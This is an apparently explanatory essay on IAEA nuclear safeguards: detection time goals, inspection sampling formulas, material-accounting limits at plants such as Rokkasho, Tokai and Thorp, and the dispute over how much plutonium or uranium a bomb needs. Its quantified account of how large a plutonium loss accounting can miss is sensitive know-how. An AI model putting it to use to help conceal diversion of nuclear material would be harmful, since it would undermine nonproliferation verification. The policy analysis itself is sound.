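The IAEA had a practical reason for not insisting on a one-week limit. To take the complete inventory that closes a material balance, the operator must shut the process down and, ideally, put the material into a form that instruments can measure accurately. The IAEA noted in 1983 that this often takes more than seven to ten days, so a plant that had to do it that frequently could have no time left for production.

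The IAEA concluded that four shutdowns a year for complete inventories were the most it could ask for in practice. Most operators were reluctant to consider more than one or two. Complete inventories may therefore not reveal a loss for three months to a year. That is soon enough for natural and low-enriched uranium, and the IAEA requires at least one complete inventory a year everywhere.

For more sensitive materials, the agency relies on partial checks between yearly stocktakings. In 1983 inspectors reviewed the film from cameras over spent fuel ponds every two or three months. Plutonium and HEU in a working plant keep moving, so the operator takes frequent partial inventories that disturb production as little as possible. At some larger plants the agency also keeps inspectors on site continuously. It was then also studying near-real-time accountancy, which combines very frequent partial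 inventories with readings from the plant's own process instruments. These checks make a two-week or one-month detection goal possible at a bulk-handling plant, but they are less complete than the yearly stocktaking.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, published figures from the agency's internal reporting in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (2017). According to these figures, in 2000 the IAEA fully met its timeliness goals at 85 percent of the facilities with direct-use material and partly met them at another 7 percent. Partly meeting the goals meant that inspectors had done the required work in more than 70 percent of the intervals in which the plant held at least one SQ, without overrunning certain other deadlines by more than 30 percent.

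These figures are hard to reconcile with the account of Patrick Roberts, a political scientist at Virginia Tech. In *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, Roberts (2012) writes that the agency rarely met its timeliness goals and lacked the resources for many more inspections. For 2000, at least, Heinonen's numbers are the better evidence, because they come from the agency's own evaluation of each facility. But they measure whether inspectors made the planned checks on schedule rather than how well those checks detect missing material, and a plant could get a perfect score even if the schedule was too slow.

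People outside the agency cannot easily update the comparison. According to Heinonen, the 2010 annual report no longer separated timeliness from quantity, and the 2015 report contained no figures on goal attainment.

### Too long for the material, too short for diplomacy

Cochran accepted the seven-to-ten-day estimate but found it "puzzling" that the detection goal based on it was a month. With monthly inspections, a state that worked as fast as the IAEA assumes could finish the metal parts before inspectors were due back. If a diversion happened on a random date, the next inspection would come within ten days only about one time in three.

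Cochran also argued that both the conversion time and the goal were far too short for a political response. Ten days, or even a month, would not be enough for the agency's staff to prepare a report for the Board of Governors and for the Board to take the matter to the United Nations Security Council, let alone for governments to put pressure on the state.

Changing the detection goal can't meet both objections. A weekly goal would meet the first but not the second, because governments would still have only days to respond. If Cochran is right about diplomacy, the problem is that states are allowed to hold usable amounts of separated plutonium or HEU, and no inspection schedule can make up for that. A shorter goal might still deter a state that expected to be caught partway through.

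The criticism is softened by two facts. Conversion time excludes transport and final assembly, so a usable weapon would take somewhat longer than the time given in the table, and few states, if any, will have made every preparation assumed in the estimate. But the agency chose those assumptions because it could not rule them out, so it can't reasonably use them to set the conversion time and then discount them when the goal turns out to be too long.

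### The IAEA's case that a sudden diversion is unlikely

The IAEA gave its main defence in 1983, long before Cochran wrote. It argued that short detection times matter only for an abrupt diversion. If a state instead collected one SQ in small amounts over years, the yearly material balance would be the relevant check. The agency thought both unlikely, and abrupt diversion the less likely of the two. A state that diverted material abruptly would know that the next inventory would expose it, if nothing else did sooner. It could also leave the NPT legally on three months' notice and take its material out of the treaty's safeguards, so the agency found it hard to see what a sudden diversion would gain.

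A state that diverts material abruptly instead of withdrawing gains time. In the same booklet the IAEA warned that other countries might read a notice of withdrawal as a declaration of intent to get nuclear weapons quickly, and might respond with economic, political and possibly military measures. The notice would give them three months to respond. Under a monthly detection goal, inspectors might take up to a month to detect an abrupt diversion. Other countries' warning would then be up to a month shorter than the time the state needs to make the weapon parts, and they might have no warning before the parts exist. A government that expected an attack might prefer abrupt diversion, even if it was sure that inspectors would find out eventually. The IAEA's argument is therefore much weaker for a state that only needs to finish before anyone reacts than for one that fears exposure.

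The IAEA acknowledged that more countries would become capable of an abrupt diversion as reprocessing and enrichment plants spread, and it wanted stronger checks at those plants, possibly including continuous inspection. Heinonen explains that the agency's overall evaluations still gave less weight to the timeliness part of the inspection goal than to the quantity part, because quantity mattered more for concluding that nobody had diverted material.

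The agency's timeliness goals also offer no protection against a programme that uses undeclared material or plants, because they cover only the disappearance of material that a state has declared. Roberts looked at the four most prominent cases of illicit nuclear activity in the years up to 2012 and found that the agency had apparently met the goals in all of them while the activity went on. It detected the violations only in North Korea.

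### Longer limits where the agency trusts the whole picture

The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 led the IAEA to look for undeclared activities as well as missing material. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997. If a state has both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force, and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the agency can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency calls this the "broader conclusion" and first drew one in 1999.

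The broader conclusion affects the time limits because the standard estimate for spent fuel assumes that a hidden reprocessing plant is ready to use. If the agency is satisfied that no such plant exists, the state would have to build one first. Larrimore reports that the agency therefore lengthened the goal for spent fuel at reactors from three months to a year, on the assumption that it would probably notice the preparations. Laura Rockwood, a former section head in the agency's legal office, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that inspections at a power reactor using low-enriched uranium could fall from four a year to one.

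The IAEA presented this system, known as integrated safeguards, to its Board in 2002. The agency had a strong incentive to save effort. Roberts notes that between 1987 and 2010 the material under safeguards, measured in SQs, grew fivefold while inspection days stayed roughly constant. The longer limit is sound if the agency would notice a hidden reprocessing plant. The agency judges this from intelligence, satellite images and environmental samples, and outsiders can check that judgement less easily than they can check a visit every three months.

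Since then the agency has gone further with plans tailored to each state, which it calls state-level approaches. The older rulebook, the Safeguards Criteria, prescribed the same checks for every plant of a given type and assumed that any state might be able to convert diverted material. Under the newer approach, analysts map the acquisition paths open to a particular state and consider six factors, including its technical capabilities and record of cooperation. They then set a performance target for each step, such as how likely inspectors should be to detect the diversion of one SQ within a given period.

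In 2014 the IAEA had such plans for 53 states. It told its Board that it intended to extend them gradually to all states with safeguards agreements (IAEA 2014).

Rockwood recounts that Russia challenged the idea in 2012, and that other states shared its worry that the agency would make political and subjective judgements about individual countries. The complaint resembles the demand for equal treatment that helped create SAGSI. It was not new to the agency's planners, who, according to Larrimore, had adopted "differentiation without discrimination" as a guiding principle about a decade earlier. In 2014 the IAEA assured its members that the approach would create no new obligations and would apply the same elements to every state. The dispute has since cooled, and the IAEA reported in 2025 that its General Conference had welcomed these clarifications.

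A tailored plan can make more sense than a uniform one, especially for a country with only one or two reactors, but it is much harder for outsiders to judge because each plan is an internal document. Larrimore was concerned that although SAGSI's reasoning can be used to set how quickly inspectors should detect missing declared plutonium, there is no equivalent calculation for how often they should look for a secret plant.

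### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary defined detection time as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. The 2022 edition redefined it as an estimate of the time available for detecting a step on a state's route to a weapon. That edition's chapter on safeguards concepts has no entry listing the detection goals of one month, three months and a year.

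But the IAEA still uses the one-month goal. In November 2025 it described its timeliness goals as performance targets that determine how often and how intensively inspectors check. For 2024 it drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both kinds of agreement in force, and the remaining states do not qualify for the longer limits.

Inspectors cannot meet the monthly limit when they have no access, as happened in Iran. Verification of Iran's HEU was already overdue when the reminder of July 2025 went out. By November, according to Ynetnews' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*, inspectors had been without access for five months. The agency had also lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on earlier measurements, and restoring it would be difficult and take a long time.

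A year later the IAEA still had not verified the stock. In a confidential report in November 2026, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency called the lack of information "a matter of proliferation concern". Iran replied that it could not discuss resuming inspections while the United States was threatening to attack it again. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor that September, but its fuel is enriched to only 4.5 percent, and fresh fuel of that kind falls under the one-year detection goal.

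The monthly limit gave the agency a clear date after which it could say that a check was late without accusing Iran of diverting anything, but it could not get inspectors access. Cochran feared that a month would leave too little time for diplomacy. In this case diplomats have had seventeen months, and inspectors still have not seen the uranium.

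## How the quantities become inspection work, and where measurement falls short

Inspectors also have to decide how much of a plant to check. A plant may hold tens of thousands of containers, and the IAEA has never had the staff to measure them all. It reported in its 1983 booklet that in 1979 it carried out only 39 percent of the inspection days it had agreed with governments under the NPT, and in 1981 only about 54 percent. How thoroughly inspectors check depends on the two other numbers SAGSI recommended, the probability of detecting a diversion and the probability of a false alarm.

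### Detection probability and false alarms

The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of a goal quantity, such as one SQ of plutonium. It also aims to keep the chance of a false alarm, where the checks point to a loss when nothing is missing, below 5 percent.

The agency explained in 1983 that it used the 5 percent figure only to calculate sample sizes. Far fewer alarms would lead to a wrong accusation, because inspectors look for an innocent cause before drawing a conclusion and usually find a misprint, a measurement error or a broken instrument.

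Physics gives no reason to prefer a 95 percent chance of detection to 80 or 99 percent. The IAEA conceded that it could not know how a government would perceive the risk of exposure, and that the assurance other countries need is a matter of judgement. A 50 percent chance of exposure might deter a cautious government, but even 95 percent might not satisfy a worried neighbour. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a 2023 paper, describes the target as a deliberate trade-off between the chance of detection and the number of measurements, with quickly diminishing returns.

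The 90 to 95 percent range no longer applies to every check, now that the IAEA sets its targets state by state. The agency's 2022 glossary gives a 50 percent chance of detecting a gross defect as an example of how intensively inspectors might check fresh reactor fuel.

### How many containers to check

Suppose a store holds $N$ cans of plutonium, and any $D$ of them together contain one goal quantity. Inspectors pick $n$ cans at random and test whether each one holds what the operator declared. A single bad can is enough to start an investigation, so they miss the diversion only if all $D$ bad cans lie outside the sample. Each bad can has a chance of $1 - n/N$ of lying outside it. Treating the cans as independent, the chance that all of them do is

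$$\beta = \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{D}$$

and solving for the sample size gives

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the chance the agency accepts of missing the diversion, so 0.05 means a 95 percent chance of detection. The formula comes from a statistics volume of the agency's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (IAEA 1982), which gives the exponent as the mass in one item divided by the goal quantity. Inspectors round the result up.

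If there are 100 cans of 2 kg each and the goal quantity is 8 kg, four cans make up that quantity, and the formula gives a sample of 53 cans for a 95 percent chance of detection. The table shows how the sample size changes with the goal quantity and the chance of detection.

| Goal quantity | Cans that make it up | Sample for 50 percent | Sample for 90 percent | Sample for 95 percent | Sample for 99 percent |
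|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 4 | 16 | 44 | 53 | 69 |
| 4 kg | 2 | 30 | 69 | 78 | 90 |
| 2 kg or less | 1 | 50 | 90 | 95 | 99 |

At a goal of 8 kg, checking 16 cans gives a 50 percent chance of detection. Raising the chance from 90 to 95 percent takes 9 more cans, and raising it from 95 to 99 percent takes another 16. Once a single can holds the goal quantity or more, sampling saves almost no work, because there may be only one bad can out of 100, and inspectors must check 95 cans to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

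The formula slightly overstates how many cans inspectors must sample, because the cans are not independent. If one bad can is outside the sample, the others are slightly less likely to be outside it too. An exact calculation for the 8 kg case gives 52 cans instead of 53. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, an IAEA study, Krieger and Burr found that the exact method never needs more samples than the formula and saves at most three in any case relevant to safeguards. They recommend it where samples are expensive.

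A sample designed to detect a loss of 8 kg can also detect smaller losses. By checking 53 cans out of 100, inspectors have about a 78 percent chance of finding a loss of 4 kg and a 53 percent chance of finding a single missing can. Halving the SQ would raise the chance of catching a 4 kg loss in this store from 78 to 95 percent, but inspectors would have to check 25 more cans.

Halving the goal quantity nearly doubles the number of samples needed when that quantity is spread over many small containers. One of the manual's examples is a store of 360 containers of mixed-oxide powder, a blend of plutonium and uranium for reactor fuel, with 0.375 kg of plutonium in each. A goal of 8 kg requires 48 samples, and a goal of 4 kg would require 89. That is an increase of 85 percent, compared with 47 percent for the 2 kg cans.

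Real plants hold several kinds of item, and the missing material could come from any of them. The manual's example is a low-enriched uranium fuel plant with seven groups of items and a goal of 1,500 kg of uranium, which is one SQ at 5 percent enrichment. Inspectors calculate the sample for each group as if the whole loss had come from that group. The samples total 994 of the plant's 67,730 items.

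This works however the loss is divided among the groups. If a fraction $f$ of the missing uranium comes from one group, the sample in that group misses it with a probability of about $\beta^f$. The fractions add up to 1, so multiplying the probabilities for all the groups gives $\beta$ again. For three divisions of the 1,500 kg, the agency's statisticians calculated that the chance of missing the loss was between 4.3 and 4.9 percent. Their game-theory model, in which the diverter and the inspector each choose their best strategy against the other, led to almost the same samples.

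The method depends on every item in a group holding about the same mass. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the masses vary, as is likely in a working plant. If some containers hold more than the average, fewer of them add up to one SQ, and a sample calculated from the average may be too small.

Still, the SQ is a sound basis for planning inspections of countable items. The agency can choose the size of loss it wants to detect and the probability of detecting it, then calculate how many items to check. If governments wanted a goal of 4 kg, they would have to pay for more inspections, but inspectors could use the same method.

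### The smallest loss accounting can detect

In a bulk-handling facility, a larger sample helps only up to a point. Some measurement errors vary from one weighing to the next and largely average out as measurements accumulate. Systematic errors repeat in the same direction, as when a scale always reads slightly high, and they grow with the amount of material. The 1982 manual warns that the equation for the number of precise measurements can give an impossible result, which means the systematic errors are too large for the chosen probability of detection. The planner then has to accept a larger chance of missing the loss.

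The IAEA summarised this limit in a quantity called the expected accountancy capability, $E$, the smallest loss that it could expect material accounting to detect:

$$E = 3.29\,\sigma A$$

$A$ is the throughput, the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between two complete inventories. $\sigma$ is the relative measurement error, so $\sigma A$ is the typical size of the MUF, in kilograms, when nothing is missing.

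The 3.29 comes from the probabilities that SAGSI recommended. When nothing is missing, measured values of the MUF follow a bell curve centred on zero, and 5 percent of them exceed $1.645\,\sigma A$, so an alarm set at that level has a false alarm rate of 5 percent. When an amount $L$ is missing, the curve shifts upwards by $L$. For 95 percent of the results to lie above the alarm level, $L$ has to exceed that level by another $1.645\,\sigma A$, for a total of $3.29\,\sigma A$.

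For the hypothetical fuel plant described earlier, which handles 200 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of half a percent, $E$ is 3.3 kg, so accounting can comfortably reveal the loss of one SQ (8 kg). At an error of 1 percent, $E$ reaches 8 kg when a plant handles about 240 kg between inventories, and commercial reprocessing plants handle thousands of kilograms.

The best-known case is the plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan, designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. In 1990 Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimated $E$ for the plant at 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 SQs. He assumed a measurement error of 1 percent, the international standard at the time, and one inventory a year. Lyman (2005) returned to the estimate in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and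 argued that little had changed.

Miller's figure implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. To bring $E$ down to 8 kg, the plant would need a measurement error of about 0.03 percent, one-thirtieth of the standard. With an error of 1 percent, the alarm level would be 123 kg. If 8 kg disappeared, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5 percent to about 6 percent, so the yearly balance could hardly detect the loss of one SQ.

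People quote both ten and thirty SQs for Rokkasho, but the two figures describe different quantities. Ten SQs is the typical measurement error. Shirley Johnson, a former head of the IAEA's Rokkasho safeguards project, wrote in 2009 that a 1 percent error on 8,000 kg of plutonium is 80 kg, or ten SQs. Miller's figure of thirty SQs is how large a loss must be to stand out from that error with 95 percent confidence, which is about three times the error itself.

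Lyman also thought that the 1970s probabilities were too lax after the attacks of 11 September 2001. People had come to accept more false alarms at airports, and he argued that they should accept more at plutonium plants too. But changing the probabilities would not make the 8 kg goal achievable at a plant of this size. If the agency treated every positive MUF as an alarm, it would raise a false alarm half the time when nothing was missing, and the loss it could detect with 95 percent confidence would still be 123 kg, or 15 SQs. With 99 percent confidence and a 1 percent false alarm rate, $E$ would rise to nearly 350 kg.

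Taking inventories more often helps more, because $E$ shrinks as the throughput between inventories does. Four inventories a year, the most the IAEA thought it could ask of an operator, would reduce $E$ at Rokkasho to about 60 kg for a loss within one quarter. Miller showed that weekly inventories would make it possible to detect an abrupt loss of one SQ. Lyman objects, as the IAEA had in 1983, that each inventory would take the whole week.

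### Inspection goals of several significant quantities

The IAEA knew about the problem well before Miller's paper. In 1983 it put measurement uncertainty at around 1 percent of the material measured, and acknowledged that at a large plant this could be considerably more than one SQ. It thought it unreasonable to set inspectors a technically impossible target, so the inspection goal for an individual plant could be larger than one SQ.

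At that time the large plants that processed plutonium or HEU were mostly in nuclear-weapon states, and none was under IAEA safeguards. The agency said that, with one exception, accounting at the smaller plants it did inspect could still detect the loss of one SQ, "although sometimes with difficulty".

The larger goals applied to a few plants that processed low-enriched uranium, where the agency went as high as five SQs, or 375 kg of uranium-235. At 5 percent enrichment, that is 7.5 tonnes of uranium. The IAEA argued that a state would still have to enrich this uranium further or irradiate it in a reactor, and that inspectors would have other chances to notice. This is a fair argument for low-enriched uranium, provided that the agency would detect a secret enrichment plant, but it does not apply to separated plutonium, which needs neither step.

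For large plutonium plants, the agency adopted an "accountancy verification goal" based on $E$, and therefore on what instruments could detect. According to Lyman, the term does not appear in the 1991 inspection criteria or the 2001 glossary. Some people saw its removal as a sign of stricter standards, while Lyman suspected that the removal also hid how poorly accounting performed.

Removing the relaxed goal did not improve the measurements. The current glossary sets the quantity part of the inspection goal at one SQ and makes no exception for large plants. This single goal is stricter, but governments can no longer tell from it how much plutonium could go missing without the accounting revealing it.

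Publishing the significant quantity alongside the achievable detection limit for each large plant would satisfy both sides of the old dispute between the State Department and the NRC staff over unreachable goals.

### The discrepancies at Tokai

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, Japan, illustrates these limits. It started making mixed-oxide fuel in 1988, and plutonium powder soon stuck to the inside of its gloveboxes, sealed cabinets with built-in gloves for handling the material. The operator, the state corporation PNC, worked with the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States on an instrument that could measure this residue without opening the boxes. The measurements had an uncertainty of about 15 percent.

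By 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium, more than eight SQs. Fifteen percent of 69 kg is about 10 kg, so even if all of it was in the gloveboxes, the instrument could not measure it accurately enough to rule out the loss of one SQ. The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the boxes open, remove the material and analyse it chemically. PNC refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the discrepancy public that year. PNC then shut the plant down and spent about $100 million removing and cleaning the old gloveboxes and installing new ones. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

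That result supports the innocent explanation, since most of the plutonium was where PNC had said. But the IAEA needed more than two years after the disclosure to establish this, against a detection goal of one month. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014), a working paper that builds on Lyman's earlier one, adds that the remainder was still at least one SQ.

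The site also held scrap from decades of fuel research, which press reports said contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. Much of the scrap was impure, and instruments could measure such scrap only to within 10 to 50 percent, while the international standard was 4 percent. With a 10 percent measurement uncertainty, the smallest detectable loss from 150 kg is about 49 kg, or six SQs. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme with the operator to process the scrap into a uniform form that laboratories could analyse.

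The older reprocessing plant at Tokai, which opened in 1977, had a different kind of discrepancy. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the incoming spent fuel was supposed to contain. The difference was about 25 SQs and nearly 3 percent of all the plutonium estimated to have passed through the plant. A few months later the government attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the fuel's metal cladding and 29 kg to radioactive decay into americium, which left 59 kg unexplained.

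The 206 kg is a shipper-receiver difference, not an ordinary MUF. Reactor operators estimate how much plutonium their spent fuel contains, and the first good measurement comes only after the reprocessing plant has dissolved the fuel, so some of the missing plutonium may never have existed. Lyman still doubted the restated figures, because Japan had accounted to the kilogram for the plutonium in cladding and liquid waste, which is among the hardest to measure. Even the lower figure is more than seven SQs. The plant had taken about 25 years to process roughly 7 tonnes of plutonium, less than Rokkasho would process in one year at its design capacity.

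France has had similar trouble. When a mixed-oxide plant at Cadarache closed in 2004, its operator expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium stuck in the gloveboxes. In 2009 the French Atomic Energy Commission said that the clean-up had already recovered 22 kg and that the total might reach 39 kg. Finding extra plutonium is less worrying than finding some missing, but the plant's books had been wrong by several SQs for years, and a loss of the same size could have gone unnoticed just as easily.

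None of these cases is evidence of diversion, and Kuperman and colleagues note that the IAEA has never accused Japan of intending it. But they show that when accounting can't resolve a discrepancy, someone has to take the plant apart, which the operator has good reason to put off.

### What seals, cameras and frequent accounting add

The standard reply to these figures is that the IAEA does not rely on accounting alone. Eight kilograms of plutonium can leave a plant only through a door, a pipe or some other opening. If seals, cameras and resident inspectors have covered those openings all year and recorded nothing unusual, a large MUF is far less worrying than it would be in an unmonitored plant. The IAEA described the state of accounting in 1983 as "obviously not entirely satisfactory" and said that better containment and surveillance had to make up for it.

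Harms, Mullen and colleagues (1981), in *Design Features to Facilitate IAEA Safeguards at Mixed-Oxide Fuel Fabrication Plants*, a study for the US NRC, modelled plants of several sizes on paper. In this model, inspectors could meet the detection goals for abrupt losses at plants that processed up to about 1,500 kg of plutonium a year. At 1,500 kg, inspectors could meet the goals for gradual losses only if the operator also changed how the plant measured its material. One such change was to analyse the incoming powder and the finished pellets by the same method, so that systematic errors would partly cancel out.

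For plants of 8,000 to 10,000 kg a year, the study concluded that surveillance would have to supplement accounting. It proposed enclosing all the nuclear material, including scrap and waste, in a single containment with as few openings as possible. Instruments would monitor the openings in regular use, and an inspector would be present whenever anyone unsealed any other opening. The engineers showed only that the idea looked feasible. They estimated that the design features they analysed would cost several percent of the plant's price.

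A reprocessing plant is harder to watch than a fuel plant. Kuperman and colleagues point out that cameras can cover the spent fuel pool and seals can protect storage tanks, but that neither can cover large parts of the plant in between because of the many pipes, valves and pumps there. They consider these measures useful alongside accounting but not a replacement for it.

Nobody can say how much assurance surveillance adds, either. The IAEA wrote in 1983 that it had no satisfactory method for quantifying this, so it could not calculate the overall chance of detection at a plant that used both accounting and surveillance. The 90 to 95 percent target applied only to the accounting checks. At Rokkasho, the accounting has almost no power to detect the loss of one SQ, so nearly all the assurance would have to come from surveillance, whose contribution is unquantified.

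Surveillance also works only while it is unbroken. If a camera fails in a store of sealed cans, inspectors can draw a new sample and re-establish what is there, but in the process area of a large reprocessing plant, measuring everything again will not show whether 8 kg of plutonium is gone.

Near-real-time accountancy was supposed to narrow this gap through very frequent partial inventories. Each balance covers a small throughput, so a sudden loss should stand out. How well this works depends on how accurately the plant's instruments can measure material inside running equipment.

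In 2001 Euratom inspectors and BNFL, which operated the British reprocessing plant Thorp at Sellafield, declared that near-real-time accountancy there was "fully operational". In 2005 BNFL discovered that a broken feed pipe had been leaking dissolved fuel for months. The leaked liquid contained about 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 SQs. The plant's safeguards staff noticed an anomaly eight months after the leak began, and it took another month to find the cause.

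The accountants did notice the leak before the safety instruments, several of which were faulty. The leak was also just ahead of the tank where the plant first measured its plutonium, so any accounting system would have had difficulty detecting it. But Euratom had the same one-month goal as the IAEA and access to the operator's data, and there is no sign that its inspectors raised the alarm any earlier. BNFL said afterwards that its accounting was never designed to track material in near real time, which is hard to reconcile with its claims four years earlier.

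### Rokkasho in 2026

Rokkasho was meant to do better than these older plants. The IAEA, the Japanese government, the operator and laboratories in several countries began designing its safeguards in the early 1990s, before most of the plant was built. The system relies on instruments that monitor solutions in the plant's tanks, inspections, and on-site chemical analysis. Outsiders know the details mainly from papers by people who worked on the system.

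The IAEA shares a laboratory with the operator instead of having its own. Lyman attributes this to cost and convenience and thinks it creates an opportunity for tampering. One of the monitoring systems, which measures fairly pure mixtures of plutonium and uranium, has a total uncertainty of 6 percent. By the formula for $E$, it could detect an 8 kg loss on its own only if it were monitoring no more than about 40 kg of plutonium. This calculation slightly overstates the problem, because an error that stays the same from one reading to the next cancels out when the operator compares them.

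Johnson acknowledged in 2006 that even with an overall error of 0.7 to 0.8 percent, the system could not come close to detecting the loss of one SQ. For that reason, Johnson wrote in 2009, the IAEA requires added assurance from other measures, many of which inspectors could carry out during random, short-notice inspections. Kuperman and colleagues reported in 2014 that the agency had not yet introduced them. They present Johnson's remarks as an admission by the IAEA, which is a slight overstatement because Johnson was a former official. However, nobody they cite claims that the plant can meet the goal by accounting.

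The team that designed the system named "open and full cooperation" between the agency, the state and the operator as the most important factor in its success. Japan has largely provided this cooperation. Lyman worries that the same equipment would achieve much less in a state that does not cooperate, where safeguards matter most.

All these estimates for Rokkasho are still predictions, because the plant has yet to begin commercial operation. Construction started in 1993, and Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) counted 27 postponements by May 2026. The deadline was then the end of March 2027. The prefecture's governor said the plant would "definitely be delayed" again, but the national government stood by the date. The last postponement was due to a slow review of the plant's earthquake design, according to *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant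 delayed until at least 2027* (2024) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent expert group. In September 2026 the fuel-recycling policy still had no clear path forward, according to a Japan Times article reposted in nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

*New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) reports that the operator expects to separate the first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028, and to reach 3.2 tonnes a year in the fiscal year that begins in April 2030. That is less than half the throughput Miller assumed, so the minimum detectable loss would be smaller too.

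How much smaller depends on the measurement error, and the published standard has changed little. Lyman found that the IAEA's expected uncertainty for a reprocessing plant was 1 percent in 2001, the same as in 1990. Under the 2022 glossary, inspectors are to compare an operator's measurements with "international target values", which are benchmark accuracies for measurement methods. Meeting them is one factor that can count in a state's favour when the agency plans its inspections.

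If the operator closed a single balance over the first 0.6 tonnes, $E$ at 1 percent would be about 20 kg. For a year at 3.2 tonnes, it would be about 105 kg, or 13 SQs, at 1 percent and about 74 kg, or 9 SQs, at Johnson's 0.7 percent. The operator also plans to start making mixed-oxide fuel at a new plant in the same fiscal year, using 2 tonnes of plutonium. At the half percent that the IAEA expects of such plants, accounting there could detect a loss of about 33 kg, or 4 SQs.

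## Whether 8 kg and 25 kg are too high

The IAEA's most persistent critics want the 8 kg figure for plutonium lowered because they think a bomb needs less, even though accounting at a large plutonium plant cannot detect the loss of 8 kg. The published evidence on how much material a bomb needs is better for plutonium than for uranium.

### What governments and historians have disclosed

Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, made the fullest case for lower figures. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (1995), they pointed to the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, which reportedly contained 6.1 kg of plutonium, about a quarter less than one SQ. It was the second plutonium bomb ever exploded and had the same design as the first, which American scientists had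 tested in New Mexico some three weeks earlier.

Later weapons needed less plutonium. By the mid-1990s, American classification rules allowed the Department of Energy's weapon experts to acknowledge that 4 kg can be enough for a weapon. This is the best evidence in the dispute, because the US government knows how much a weapon needs and usually keeps it secret. Officials did not say that 4 kg was the minimum, and it probably isn't. In 2015 Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues estimated that modern thermonuclear weapons contain about 3 kg on average.

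Modern warheads draw on decades of testing, so they are a poor guide to a state's first attempt. The Nagasaki bomb is a closer comparison because the Americans were also beginners in 1945, although they had an enormous budget and some of the world's best physicists, and they tested the design before using it. Shea argued in defence of the IAEA's figure that a state that could not test might well use more than 6.1 kg to be safe. We can't tell how much more from these published masses, because none of them comes from an untested first bomb.

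Cochran and Paine cite no official statement for uranium comparable to the 4 kg figure for plutonium. The mass needed also depends more on who is building the bomb. Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper note in *Significant Quantities Rant* (2012) that China would need far less highly enriched uranium than a terrorist group willing to settle for the simplest design. These three nonproliferation specialists find the case for lower quantities convincing "at least in some contexts", and the rest of the dispute is largely about which ones.

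### How much the losses explain

The IAEA's threshold amounts include material that a workshop loses in manufacture. If it loses a fraction $\ell$ of the material it starts with, a device containing $m$ kilograms requires a starting amount of

$$M = \frac{m}{1-\ell}$$

The agency has never published a loss rate, but the formula gives the loss rate at which each published mass would justify 8 kg. The last column assumes a loss of one quarter.

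| Plutonium in the device | Loss that would make 8 kg the right figure | Starting amount if a quarter is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 kg (Nagasaki) | 24 percent | 8.1 kg |
| 4 kg (US official statement) | 50 percent | 5.3 kg |
| 3 kg (modern average) | 63 percent | 4 kg |
| 1 kg (NRDC proposal) | 88 percent | 1.3 kg |

The 8 kg figure looks like the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb plus a quarter for waste. Cochran gave much the same explanation in 1994. He said that officials usually quoted five or six kilograms for a first-generation bomb, and that the IAEA added an allowance for losses. But the United Nations annex that supplied the figure does not derive it this way, so the match may be a coincidence. If 4 kg is enough for a bomb, as the American government acknowledges, 8 kg is right only if half the plutonium is lost in manufacture.

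Cochran and Paine thought the IAEA should make no allowance for "lost" material, because a bomb-maker can recover a significant fraction of it. That is a fair objection to a fixed allowance, but recovery takes time. The IAEA assumes that a state could turn metal into weapon parts in seven to ten days. A state working that fast might have to leave its scrap unrecovered, while one that could wait for months would recover much of it. An inspector who wants to be cautious about the mass should assume that the state can wait, even though the cautious assumption for the time limit is that it is working fast.

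Some people argue that the SQ is too *low* because some material is lost in processing. In early 2023, TRT World's *UN nuclear watchdog presses Iran on uranium enrichment at near bomb-grade* gave one SQ of uranium enriched to 60 percent as about 42 kg. A senior diplomat cautioned that one bomb would in practice take more than 55 kg, since enriching the uranium further wastes some of it. Fifty-five kilograms contains 33 kg of uranium-235, so the diplomat seems to have started from the IAEA's 25 kg and allowed for losing about a quarter of the uranium-235. If so, the remark can't help settle whether 25 kg is right, because it is based on that figure. Cochran's calculation for 20 percent uranium, in which a plant recovers nearly all the uranium-235, also suggests that a careful state could waste much less.

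### The proposal to cut the figures eightfold

NRDC published the first version of its report in August 1994, when Europe was worried about nuclear smuggling. German authorities had just broken up a deal, reportedly to sell 4 kg of weapon-usable plutonium for $250 million. Newspapers that summer put the plutonium needed for one bomb at about 6 to 10 kg, more than the smugglers were offering.

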